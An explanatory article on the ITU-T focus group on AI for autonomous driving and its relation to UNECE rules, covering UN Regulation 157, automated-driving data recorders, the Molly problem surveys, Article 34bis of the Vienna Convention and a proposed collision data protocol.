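# The ITU-T Focus Group on AI for Autonomous and Assisted Driving and the UN Regulation of Automated Vehicles

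## The UN bodies involved and the focus group's mandate, 2018 to 2019

The ITU-T Focus Group on AI for Autonomous and Assisted Driving (FG-AI4AD) was a temporary working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. From January 2020 to September 2022, its members studied how to judge whether an AI system drives well enough for public roads. They could not regulate vehicles, which is the job of governments. Governments that want common rules write them at another UN organisation, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. So the focus group took its ideas to UNECE, where governments adopted rules in June 2026 for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis.

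Some of the group's proposals resemble those rules, but that alone is little evidence that the group influenced them, because several of the ideas were already circulating at UNECE in 2018, before the group existed.

### Who writes UN rules on driving

UNECE is one of the UN's five regional commissions, though its transport work reaches far beyond Europe. Guichard, in *A brief update on activities regarding automated and connected vehicles*, counts 59 inland transport conventions in its care. (François Guichard is secretary to the UNECE working party on automated vehicles.)

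The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) sets rules for the vehicle, working mainly under two treaties. Countries that joined the 1958 Agreement adopt UN Regulations and practise type approval, which requires a manufacturer to show a national authority that a model complies before selling it. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) describes the chain from the government through its approval authority and a technical service to the manufacturer and the suppliers. The 1958 Agreement is attractive because member countries recognise each other's approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a braking system, Japan accepts that approval without testing again, provided both countries apply the relevant regulation.

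The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), which set requirements and test procedures but do not provide for mutual recognition. It suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A GTR takes effect in a country only after that country writes it into national law.

Most of the drafting happens below the level of WP.29. Guichard (2020), in *Status report on WP.29 activities related to Automated and Connected Vehicles*, counted about 60 contracting parties, six working parties and some 40 informal groups. The working party for automated driving, GRVA, held its first session in September 2018. Its two informal groups most relevant here are FRAV (Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles), which had to set out what an automated vehicle must be able to do, and VMAD (Validation Methods for Automated Driving), which had to work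 out how to check that a vehicle meets those requirements. Informal groups only draft texts, which then go to GRVA and on to WP.29, where the contracting parties vote.

In June 2019 WP.29 also gave these groups a common safety standard in a framework document, which Guichard summarises. Under it, an automated vehicle must not cause any "non-tolerable risk". Within the conditions its makers designed it for, the vehicle must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable accident that results in injury or death.

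Traffic rules belong to a different UNECE body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1). It oversees the 1949 Geneva Convention and the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic, which require a vehicle to have a driver and set rules for the driver's behavior. WP.1 can propose amendments to the conventions and pass non-binding resolutions. In February 2018 UNECE's Inland Transport Committee asked WP.1 and WP.29 to cooperate closely on automated driving (UNECE, 2018), since self-driving cars fall under both. Late that year WP.1's secretary told WP.29 that highly automated vehicles would require further changes to the 1968 Convention, which later included the addition of Article 34bis.

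### What standing ITU had

ITU, a UN agency, has no vote in any of these meetings because it is not a contracting party to the agreements or the conventions, and only contracting parties adopt or amend the rules. It can attend, speak and submit documents, much as industry federations and standards bodies do. Guichard lists standards organisations among WP.29's stakeholders, alongside manufacturers, suppliers and consumer representatives. WP.1 is similarly open. Participants in one session included the International Organization for Standardization and a pedestrians' federation, with the self-driving company Waymo as an observer, according to the UNECE session report.

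ITU was using this access before the focus group existed. In June 2018 the WP.29 secretariat presented a discussion paper, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018). According to the minutes, ITU welcomed it. WP.29 then referred the paper to a task force on testing automated vehicles.

A focus group has less authority than ITU itself. The permanent study groups of ITU's standardization sector, ITU-T, write Recommendations, which are technical standards that are voluntary unless a national law makes them compulsory. Focus groups, which ITU describes as "arms-length" entities, can choose their own methods, membership and financing, but their products do not have the status of Recommendations. The parent study group may turn a product into a Recommendation through its normal approval procedure. ITU (2016) notes that parent groups commonly had to rework the products because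 many focus groups had members with no experience of writing technical specifications.

Focus groups have low status, but almost anyone can take part in them. FG-AI4AD was free and open to any individual from an ITU member country, whether or not their employer belonged to ITU. Its parent was Study Group 16, which handles multimedia. When the focus group closed in September 2022, it passed three deliverables to Study Group 16 "for further deliberation", according to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*. It could also send liaison statements to UNECE. These are formal letters that one standards body uses to inform another of its work, and they bind neither body. An idea from the group could become a UN Regulation only if someone at UNECE took it up.

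### The terms of reference

Study Group 16 approved the group's terms of reference on 17 October 2019, and ITU sent them to its members in a circular the next month (ITU, 2019). Bryn Balcombe of the Autonomous Drivers Alliance (ADA), a British organisation, chaired the group. ADA had led discussions at ITU's AI for Good summit in May 2019. According to ITU's press release, their theme was a public expectation that the law should hold AI drivers to the same standards as human drivers.

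The central aim was a "universal minimal performance threshold" for AI that performs driving functions. To explain where the threshold should lie, the drafters divided safe driving into two parts. They assigned "vehicle performance" to WP.29. This covered the platform, the drive-by-wire actuators and the sensing, processing and communications equipment on which the AI software runs. They placed "driver performance", which had until then meant the skills, behaviour and licensing of human beings, closer to WP.1. The focus group would concentrate on the AI's behaviour as driver. In practice, the division of labour at UNECE was less clear. FRAV, a group under WP.29, listed adherence to traffic rules and interaction with other road users among its functional requirements, as Balcombe's own slides show, and both are driver performance by the drafters' definition.

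Under objective (g), the group was to support the ongoing efforts of WP.1 and WP.29 on automated and assisted driving. The wording placed no obligation on UNECE in return. Other objectives covered what police, accident investigators, insurers and courts would need to know about collisions and near-misses, and the technical or proprietary obstacles to obtaining the data. The group's best-known test case, the Molly problem of 2020, grew out of this interest in what information a vehicle can provide after a crash. Another task, which looks the hardest, was to define words such as "careless", "reckless", "aware" and "competent" so that software can implement them and humans can still understand them.

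Those words come from three public expectations of an AI driver listed at the start of the document. On 21 January 2020, at the London workshop that opened the group's first meeting, Balcombe turned them into "three proofs" and linked each to an article of the 1949 Geneva Convention. ITU published the slides.

| Expectation (October 2019) | Basis in the Geneva Convention (January 2020) |
| --- | --- |
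| AI never engages in careless, dangerous or reckless driving behaviour | Article 7: the duty "not to endanger" |
| AI remains aware, willing and able to avoid collisions at all times | Article 7: the duty to avoid behaviour that might cause damage to persons or property |
| AI meets or exceeds the performance of a competent and careful human driver | Article 10: "reasonable and prudent" driving |

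Balcombe's reasoning was roughly that everyone on the road assumes other drivers are aware, willing and able to avoid a collision. Drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers break this assumption, so societies regulate against them. An AI that replaces the driver takes on the driver's duties, but how to prove that it meets them remains an open question. His model for the proof was motor racing, where race control monitors drivers' behaviour in real time.

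The legal basis is weaker than it appears in the table. Article 7 sets a general duty for all road users, including pedestrians, and Article 10 is mainly about controlling speed. Neither mentions awareness or competence. The phrase "competent and careful" is from British law, where the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The phrase was in legal use long before October 2019, so later uses do not necessarily come from the focus group. The whole argument also depends on whether software can be a "driver" under the conventions, which is for the parties to those conventions to decide, not ITU.

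In the ITU press release, Balcombe endorsed a "Turing Test" for AI on the roads, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behaviour can pass for human. The test could become the basis for an International Driving Permit for AI, which a system would keep only as long as its behaviour on the road justified it. The working plan was more modest. In ITU's *FG-AI4AD*, Balcombe described an "open collaborative pre-standardisation effort" with one work stream for outreach, one for technical specifications that might become ITU-T Recommendations, and one for guidance on everything outside their scope.

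### What the drafters took from UNECE

The drafters named two UNECE documents as starting points. One was a "Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems" (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/GRVA/2019/13). They described it as WP.29's proposal, said it included real-world test drives and driving licence tests at the level of an experienced driver, and wrote that it "provides a foundation" for the focus group.

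*Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018) came from OICA, the international association of motor vehicle manufacturers, not from WP.29. It has a UN number because the secretariat circulated it as a working document, which does not mean that governments agreed with it. GRVA had not discussed the proposal because it ran out of time at its session of January and February 2019, according to the minutes attached to *Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), OICA's slides supporting the proposal. By then OICA had prepared an updated "multi-pillar" version, and in March it introduced the approach to WP.29 in *Future Certification of Automated Driving Systems* (2019), which gives the industry's own views.

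The original proposal had three pillars. An audit would check the manufacturer's processes, physical tests on a closed track would cover worst-case scenarios, and a drive in real traffic would show how the vehicle copes with ordinary conditions. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, describe the last of these as a "driving license test" and explain why no single pillar is enough. Simulation, which they place under the audit, can produce rare events cheaply but lacks the real behaviour of other road users. Track tests are repeatable, and for that very reason a manufacturer can tune a system to pass them. Open roads are harder to game, but they mostly supply typical traffic and few emergencies. (These engineers, too, credit the three pillars to GRVA while citing OICA's slides, so the mistake in the terms of reference was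 an easy one to make.)

OICA's idea had reached UNECE well before the proposal of November 2018. In March 2018, WP.29's group on intelligent transport agreed to set up a task force on automated vehicle testing, which appears to have worked from OICA's three pillars from the start, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Testing (TFAV)*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. One of the task force's two subgroups dealt with the real-world test drive. But governments had not agreed to the concept. When the subgroups' terms of reference came before GRVA in September 2018, the German expert asked whether GRVA or WP.29 had ever agreed on the three pillars. GRVA declined to endorse the terms as they stood but let the work continue. GlobalAutoRegs' *Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD)* records that VMAD took over this work. VMAD developed the multi-pillar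 approach further, which led to UNECE's New Assessment/Test Method (NATM).

Not everyone accepted the comparison with a driving licence. In undated meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK objects that a human driver learns and a car does not. OICA replies that cars do learn, as a fleet. The UK responds that software updates will then need continuing validation, and Sweden raises the issue of compliance in use. Because the notes are undated, they do not establish who had an idea first, but they do show that UNECE delegates were discussing the licence analogy themselves.

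The other UNECE source was WP.1's resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, adopted in September 2018 and annexed to UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2018). The terms of reference correctly attribute this resolution to WP.1, which addressed it to the parties to the two conventions as guidance. UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018) noted that traffic rules, insurance, cybersecurity and data protection remained open issues. Under the terms of reference, the group is to consider WP.1's main recommendations: automated vehicles should make road safety a priority, interact safely with surrounding traffic, try to tolerate other road users' errors, react to the unforeseen in a way that minimises danger, and communicate their status and intention clearly. These recommendations already cover much of "aware, willing and able to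 avoid collisions". They do not include a measure of how good is good enough, which the drafters tried to supply through the comparison with a competent and careful human.

The permit for AI also had a precedent at RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which was the third body the drafters cited and the source of their call for a shift "from admission to continuous monitoring". In *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, Galassi and Lagrange (2020) report on the approaches that experts discussed at a European Commission workshop in November 2018, including RDW's. RDW argued that the European approval system could not cope with vehicles running more than 100 million lines of software, and it proposed a driving licence for the software. It had engaged the company Green Dino to develop a licence for AI drivers, with stages running from virtual tests through a driving exam to checks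 on compliance in use. RDW planned a first pilot for 2019.

GRVA was also discussing monitoring after sale. According to the minutes attached to UNECE's *Terms of Reference for the FRAV informal group* (2019), when FRAV first reported to GRVA in September 2019, the Swedish expert stressed that the group had to look at vehicles in use as well as new ones, and the Dutch expert pointed to VMAD's work on real-world data. A few weeks later, Study Group 16 approved its text for the focus group, which listed "in-use assessment of AI driving behaviour using onboard vehicle systems" among the tasks. On the licence test and on monitoring, then, the focus group borrowed from UNECE and its participants before 2020.

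The human benchmark is less clear because UNECE had not yet chosen one. Balcombe's slides of January 2020 describe a plan under which an automated system would have to do better than a "reference driver" in every foreseeable scenario. A crash would count as preventable, and the system would have to avoid it, if the reference driver could have avoided it. The more capable the reference driver, the fewer collisions would be excused. The candidates were an ordinary human driver, a skilled one and a driver without faults, and the choice was "still up for debate".

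## The lane keeping regulation and the Molly problem, 2020

By the middle of 2020 the UN had chosen a reference driver for automated lane keeping systems. UN Regulation No. 157 (UN R157), which covers these systems, dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It was the UN's first regulatory step towards cars that take over the driving task from the driver. The focus group took the Molly problem to GRVA three months after the regulation was adopted, so the original regulation cannot have been a response to it.

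### What UN R157 allows

The original regulation covered only passenger cars and, in practice, only slow motorway traffic. The cars had to stay in their lane and below 60 km/h. Drivers could switch the system on only where the road was closed to pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separated the two directions of traffic (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 157*, 2021).

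*UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), which includes a first set of amendments from 2021, requires the driver to stay in the seat, belted and able to take over, while the system drives. If the seat is empty for more than a second, the car issues a "transition demand", a signal to take back control. If nobody responds for at least ten seconds, the car brakes to a standstill.

In September 2020, before the regulation was in force, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The version in force since 4 January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has that limit. It also allows lane changes and covers buses, vans and trucks, but still restricts the system to roads that have a barrier and ban pedestrians.

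### The benchmark driver

UN R157 repeats WP.29's 2019 standard on reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and defines "preventable" for a few situations. The system has to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. It also has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, even though pedestrians should not be on the roads where the system operates.

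For a vehicle that cuts in, the test depends on the time to collision (TTC), meaning the seconds left until impact if both vehicles keep their speed. Once the intruding wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that difference in time if the TTC is at least v/12, and the extra 0.35 seconds leaves a margin for the brakes to take hold. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car pulls in at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.6 m/s, so the threshold is about 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the car holds its speed.

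No regulation can list every situation this way. For the rest, the system has to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The text of 2021 offers a model of such a driver as guidance, built from these values:

| Step in the driver model | Value | Basis given in the regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices that another car is changing lane | When it strays more than 0.375 m from the lane centre | Japanese research |
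| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 s | Japanese research |
| Starts to brake | After another 0.75 s | "Common data in Japan" |
| Reaches full braking | After another 0.6 s, at 0.774 g | Experiments in Japan and by the US road safety agency NHTSA |

The model driver therefore needs 1.15 seconds to get from noticing a danger to braking. At 60 km/h the car covers 19 metres in that time and needs roughly 42 metres in all to stop for a stationary obstacle. If a simulation shows that this driver would have crashed, the collision counts as unpreventable, though the drafters expected automated systems to prevent some of those collisions.

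The annex calls its model driver "skilled and attentive", so it is closer to the skilled candidate in Balcombe's January 2020 slides than to the ordinary one. A human looking at a phone takes much longer than 1.15 seconds to react. The model can only brake, so it does not represent a good driver in situations where one would steer around the danger or would have slowed down earlier.

The focus group's terms of reference contained the same phrase eight months earlier, but both texts could have taken it from British road traffic law. The regulation names research behind the model's figures but gives no origin for the phrase. The focus group also wanted a universal threshold for AI drivers, whereas UN R157 uses the careful human as the standard for situations its specific tests don't cover. UNECE has kept the phrase since then. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats it as a "technology-neutral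 comparator" for the 2026 rules.

### What the recorder keeps

Every car with the lane keeping system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It logs the following events:

- the driver or the system activates or deactivates automated driving, with the means used to deactivate it;
- the system issues a transition demand, with the reason (for example a motorway exit, a failure or an absent driver);
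- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, which includes any braking harder than 5 m/s²;
- the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the controlled stop for a driver who does not respond or for a severe failure;
- the system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure;
- the car's event data recorder (EDR), which stores vehicle data from around a crash, receives a trigger;
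- the car is involved in a "detected collision".

The DSSAD stores each entry with the date, the time to the second (accurate to within one second), the reason where there is one, and the software version. The required data do not include the car's position, speed or anything its sensors detected. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, GRVA was considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use.

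This list suits the purpose stated in the regulation's definition, which is to establish how the system and the human driver interacted. After a crash, the police can find out who was driving and whether the system had asked the human to take over, but in Molly's case there is no human driver.

### The Molly problem and the public's answers

A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her. There are no eyewitnesses. What should happen next?

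According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the Autonomous Drivers Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised this scenario as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to kill. They left out how the collision happened so that respondents would think through the possibilities. In the nearest real case, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Its safety driver did not see her until the collision was unavoidable. ITU adds that the driver might not have noticed a lighter collision.

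Article 31 of the 1968 Vienna Convention already requires a human driver involved in an accident to stop and to help establish who was responsible, among other duties. The Molly problem extends those duties to software and adds a demand for evidence.

The focus group asked the public sixteen questions about what they would expect of the software, from 11 to 20 October 2020. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) gives the results. 97% expected the software to be aware of the collision, 94% expected it to stop at the site, 97% to warn other road users and 94% to alert the emergency services. On each of ten questions about what the software should be able to recall, between 90% and 99% agreed. 88% expected similar recall after near misses, and 72% supported banning software that lacks recall, with 15% unsure and 12% opposed.

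These percentages are weak evidence of public opinion. ITU's table gives neither the number of respondents nor how the group found them, so readers can't tell whether they resembled the general public or were mostly people close to the group. The questions were also easy to agree with. Few people will object to a car remembering where it hit a child when the question includes no drawback, such as a higher price or more surveillance. The lower figure for the ban is arguably the most informative, because that was the only question that included a penalty.

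*Automated vehicles and the morality of post-collision behavior* (Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe, 2021) reports a separate experiment, which surveyed 1,138 US residents online between November 2020 and January 2021. The analysis covers the 612 who correctly answered a deliberately difficult comprehension question. Balcombe chaired the focus group, so the study is not independent of it.

Participants read about an empty automated vehicle approaching road works. Staying in its lane carries a 0.2% risk of killing five workers, and changing lane carries a 1% risk of killing one, so the expected number of deaths is the same. In the baseline version, which did not mention what happens after a crash, 61% of participants wanted the car to change lane. Other participants learned that the car would detect only one of the two possible accidents. If it detected an accident, it would stop, call the police and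 record what had happened; otherwise it would drive on.

When the car would detect only the accident with the five workers, 48% of participants wanted it to change lane, compared with 72% when it would detect only the accident with the single worker. Participants preferred to risk the accident that the car would detect. The 24-point difference is large, given that the victims died whether or not the car detected the accident, and its behaviour afterwards could not help them.

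All participants then answered general questions. Between 91% and 94% thought automated vehicles should call the police, stop and record the accident, and between 81% and 91% thought they would. The scenario could have given participants these ideas, but those who had seen the baseline version gave similar answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant indifference, the average preference for buying a car with these abilities was between 82 and 91. Average willingness to pay for the equipment was lower, between 65 and 71.

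ITU reads this gap as a sign that the market alone might not supply the equipment and that regulation might be necessary. The argument is plausible because Molly benefits from the recorder while the car's owner pays for it. But the ratings come from two different questions, and neither involved real money, so the size of the gap means little. The sample was also entirely American, about 65% of those analysed were not men, and the comprehension question removed nearly half of the participants. The experiment supports the claim that people care about what a car does after a crash, but it is much weaker evidence of how many sensors or data fields they would buy.

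### Molly's collision in the log

UN R157 would not allow Molly's car to drive itself, because its driver's seat is empty and pedestrians use the road. The table lists the consultation's ten questions about recall and what an investigator would find for each if the car nevertheless carried a DSSAD with the original list of events.

| Respondents expected the software to recall | Yes | What the DSSAD log would show |
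| --- | --- | --- |
| The time of the collision | 99% | The time to within a second, if the car detected the collision |
| The location of the collision | 99% | Nothing |
| When it identified the collision risk | 93% | At best, when an emergency manoeuvre began |
| Whether it detected Molly | 96% | Nothing direct |
| When it detected Molly | 96% | Nothing direct |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% | Nothing |
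| When it detected her as a human | 90% | Nothing |
| Whether it took mitigating action | 98% | Only an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre |
| When it took that action | 97% | The start of such a manoeuvre, to within a second |
| What action it took | 96% | The type of manoeuvre, but not how the car braked or steered |

If the log records an emergency manoeuvre at 16:20:07 and a detected collision at 16:20:08, the investigator can conclude that the software reacted to something before the impact, because the regulation requires the log to preserve the order of events. The investigator cannot tell whether it reacted in time or reconstruct the braking, because the timestamps can be off by a second either way, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second.

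If the car made no emergency manoeuvre, the log would record only the collision. It would be the same whether the software never detected Molly, mistook her for a plastic bag, recognised her but predicted that she would stop, or braked gently, below the 5 m/s² that counts as an emergency. Each case would need a different repair, and a court might judge them differently.

If the car did not notice the collision either, the log may be empty. The original UN R157 has an entry for a detected collision and requires the car to stop after a "detectable" one, so Krügel and colleagues go too far when they write that UNECE's rules for these recorders include no provision for collision detection. But the original regulation does not specify which collisions a car must be able to detect. The version in force since 2023 improves on this by requiring a response to any collision that calls for one under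 national traffic rules and that a competent and careful human driver could be expected to recognise. A driver would normally be expected to notice hitting a child, so poor sensors are now a weak excuse for missing such a collision.

An EDR could fill some of the gaps about what the car did and when, since it typically stores speed and braking for the few seconds before a crash. The DSSAD also logs the EDR's trigger, which lets an investigator match the two records. But EDRs exist mainly to study crashes that endanger the people inside the car, and Krügel and colleagues warn that they will not trigger for collisions with vulnerable road users. A car of 1,500 kilograms that hits a child of 30 kilograms at 50 km/h loses only about 1 km/h from the impact, which would hardly register as a crash on the car's acceleration sensors. Even if an EDR did trigger, it would record the vehicle's motion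 but not how the software had classified Molly.

### GRVA's response in September 2020

The focus group brought this complaint to GRVA at its online session of 21 to 25 September 2020, before the public consultation had opened, so it could present its questions but no survey results. The agenda, GRVA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), had a slot for standards organisations to report on their AI work. According to the minutes attached to its presentation, ITU (2020) explained how it understood the division of responsibilities between WP.1 and WP.29, then used the Molly problem to suggest that EDRs and DSSADs should collect more data.

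The minutes record no discussion of which data to add. GRVA's vice-chair replied that the definition of AI and the related safety issues needed clarifying first, and he invited ITU to join VMAD, the group on validation methods. The secretary of FRAV, the group on functional requirements, invited ITU to join it too. Canada's representative was more reserved. He wanted to avoid overlap and asked for a formal mechanism for taking part in the two groups. The invitations gave ITU access to the people drafting the next rules, but ITU received no commitment on the recorder.

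Germany's amendment to UN R157, under consideration at the same session, offered an opportunity to change the recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when the UK reported on the amendment's open issues in May 2022, the additional DSSAD elements it mentioned related to lane changes.

### From AC.2 to the informal group on AI

GRVA also agreed to ask WP.29's Administrative Committee for the Coordination of Work (AC.2) how WP.29 should treat AI. The question had been open since the secretariat's 2018 paper, and a dedicated group was still years away.

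GRVA first worked on AI under a mandate from WP.29, mostly by collecting its delegations' positions. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the US expert asked in autumn 2021 what the work was supposed to produce, and Canada and the engineering body SAE International wanted definitions before any guidance. In January 2022 GRVA agreed to hold a workshop on definitions. A year later the delegates were still discussing which group should take on the subject, and Germany suggested a resolution.

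In June 2025, WP.29 adopted terms of reference for an informal working group on AI, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025). The proposal for the group, UNECE's *AI*, explains that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the manufacturers had developed them. This concern is about approving vehicles before sale rather than the questions an investigator would ask after a crash.

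The group's task has since become more modest. The original proposal called for a guidance document on best practice, but the revised terms put forward in 2026, in UNECE's *AI informal group*, describe a reference document with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission questioned whether the revision would still meet the needs of a number of contracting parties, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026). By contrast, Canada's representative urged the experts in January 2026 to engage with industry and not to regard regulation as mature enough, according to the minutes attached to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). WP.29 approved updated terms in March.

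An April 2026 draft contains the kind of definition that GRVA's vice-chair asked for in 2020. It limits "AI-based systems" to connectionist systems, in effect neural networks, trained with machine learning, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A companion catalogue lists 23 risks, from poisoned training data to "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the model no longer fits it. The catalogue also covers monitoring of systems in use, when a case like Molly's would arise.

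The group had not finished the reference document when it reported to WP.29 in June 2026. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, with the document due in June 2027, and the group scheduled a further session in Tokyo for 26 and 27 October 2026.

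## The focus group's reports and how UNECE received them, 2021 to January 2023

In September 2020, the same week the focus group presented the Molly problem to GRVA, WP.1 accepted an amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention. The amendment lets a car drive itself but leaves open whether the AI is its driver. That question bears on the focus group's basic premise, because the group had set out to judge AI as a driver.

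The group set out its objections to the amendment in FGAI4AD-02, the first of its three technical reports to be finished. Participants approved the report at an online meeting on 1 and 2 December 2021.

### Article 34bis

The amendment adds Article 34bis, under which the convention's requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on how it may operate. The United Nations text limits this effect to the territory of the country whose rules apply.

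According to ITU, the participants saw two ways to read "deemed to be satisfied". Either the system is the driver, or the vehicle has no driver and the convention allows it to drive anyway. They chose the second reading because Article 1 defines a driver as a "person who drives", and they thought the first reading would have needed different wording.

They concluded that if the car has no driver, the convention's rules for drivers, such as Article 11 on overtaking, do not bind the system. Each country would then make its own rules, so a car could face different expectations on either side of a border. Only technical regulation, mainly through WP.29, would remain international. The participants also feared that manufacturers would push countries with little bargaining power into passing favourable laws, though they gave no example.

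The second reading seems right to me as a matter of wording, but the consequences are less certain.

The second condition requires the system to comply with domestic operating rules, and Article 3 of the convention already obliges countries to make their traffic rules conform in substance to the convention's. A country that applies its ordinary overtaking rules to automated cars would stay close to Article 11, although Article 34bis does not require it to.

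The governments behind the amendment also intended some of the divergence. In the explanatory memorandum that UNECE circulated with the text, they wrote that no country has to accept automated driving, or prevent it, merely because another country allows it. Without that assurance, sceptical countries would have had a reason to object, and objections from a third of the parties would have held the amendment up. The participants' concern was still reasonable, because the article does not harmonise how automated cars behave in traffic. In 2021 UNECE asked a group of experts under WP.1 to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic.

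The second reading is awkward for the focus group itself. Balcombe's "three proofs" took the duties of an AI driver from the road traffic conventions, and if the AI is not a driver, duties that the Vienna Convention places on drivers do not reach it directly. (He cited the 1949 Geneva Convention, which Article 34bis does not change.)

The objection also came late. The amendment reached the UN in New York on 14 January 2021, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), and countries had twelve months to object. The participants approved their report six weeks before that deadline, but ITU presented it to GRVA in May 2022, four months after the deadline. GRVA has no authority over the convention in any case. Article 34bis entered into force on 14 July 2022.

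At the May session, the expert from OICA said that its members had a different view of Article 34bis. The minutes do not record their reasons. ITU's expert answered that the interpretation was the view of participants in the group's meetings, not an ITU position. That was accurate, given the status of focus groups, but it meant that no institution backed the argument. GRVA otherwise welcomed the update and noted the group's cooperation with VMAD's Subgroup 3.

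### UN rules and product liability

FGAI4AD-02 also covers what happens when Molly's family goes to court. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The participants argued that both UNECE bodies influence what the public may expect. If an authority approves a car under WP.29's rules without restricting it to dry weather, people may expect it to drive safely in the rain. WP.1's traffic rules lead a pedestrian to expect the car to stop at a red light. A car that runs the light and hits someone would then be defective as well as in breach of a traffic rule. Approval would not protect the manufacturer unless compliance with a mandatory rule had caused the defect.

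The part about WP.1 is hard to reconcile with the objection to Article 34bis. It depends on the conventions containing traffic rules for non-human drivers in future, but according to the objection, the Vienna Convention's rules for drivers no longer apply to the software. National traffic rules could create the same expectations, but national legislators would then have the influence that the participants attribute to WP.1.

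Two other points in the legal analysis conflict with the group's mandate. The terms of reference separated "vehicle performance" from "driver performance", but the participants advised against treating the vehicle and its software as two products in court, because the victim would have to find out which had failed. They also doubted the "human driver test", under which a car is defective if it drives less safely than a human. It is unclear whether the car should be compared with the average driver or the best one, and the test might excuse human failings such as slow reactions while ignoring new risks such as hacking. Yet one of the mandate's three expectations was performance at the level of a competent and careful human.

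The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software is a product. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, states that it is, and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by software updates under their control. The new rules on evidence may matter more for Molly. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but the manufacturer can only disclose data that the car has kept.

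### The data protocol

FGAI4AD-01, which participants approved at a meeting on 28 and 29 September 2022, proposes what cars should record. An automated car's software maintains a "world model", a constantly updated list of the objects around the car and how they are moving. The specification defines a common format for this list, so that a monitoring program in the car or elsewhere can check for collisions and near misses regardless of how the driving software works. The format omits raw sensor data, which keeps the files small. Most of the format comes from a data dictionary that the European standards body ETSI created for communication between vehicles.

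| Subject | What the protocol covers |
| --- | --- |
| The car | Time in milliseconds, position, identification number, size, speed, heading, acceleration and rate of turn; steering angle is optional |
| Other road users | Position and time of measurement; speed, acceleration, size and type are optional fields |
| Surroundings (optional) | Road and lane type, rainfall, whether a pedestrian is on a crossing or a pavement |
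| Event causes (optional) | Codes for events such as a crossing collision risk, children on the road, emergency braking, a red-light violation or black ice |
| Safety metrics (optional) | Whether the distance to another road user is safe |

For an investigator, this is a large improvement on the DSSAD. The record could show whether the software had detected an object where Molly was, when it did so and how the car braked, so it would distinguish several failures that look identical in the DSSAD's log. But the format has no field for a road user's predicted behaviour, so the investigator still could not tell whether the software had predicted that Molly would stop. The specification includes road user types in its minimum data, but the message format makes an object's type optional, so a record could fit the format without showing whether the software had classified Molly as human.

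The specification includes one safety metric, the SafeDistanceIndicator. It compares the lateral, longitudinal and vertical distances to another road user (LaD, LoD and VD) with minimum safe values (MSLaD, MSLoD and MSVD). The indicator is FALSE, meaning unsafe, if

LaD < MSLaD, LoD < MSLoD and VD < MSVD

all hold with a confidence of at least 90%. Otherwise it is TRUE.

Suppose the minimum values are 1 metre to the side, 10 metres lengthwise and 2 metres vertically. These numbers are illustrative, since the specification gives none. A car comes within 0.8 metres to the side and 3 metres lengthwise of a child at the same height. All three distances are too short, so the indicator is FALSE and the monitoring program can flag a near miss.

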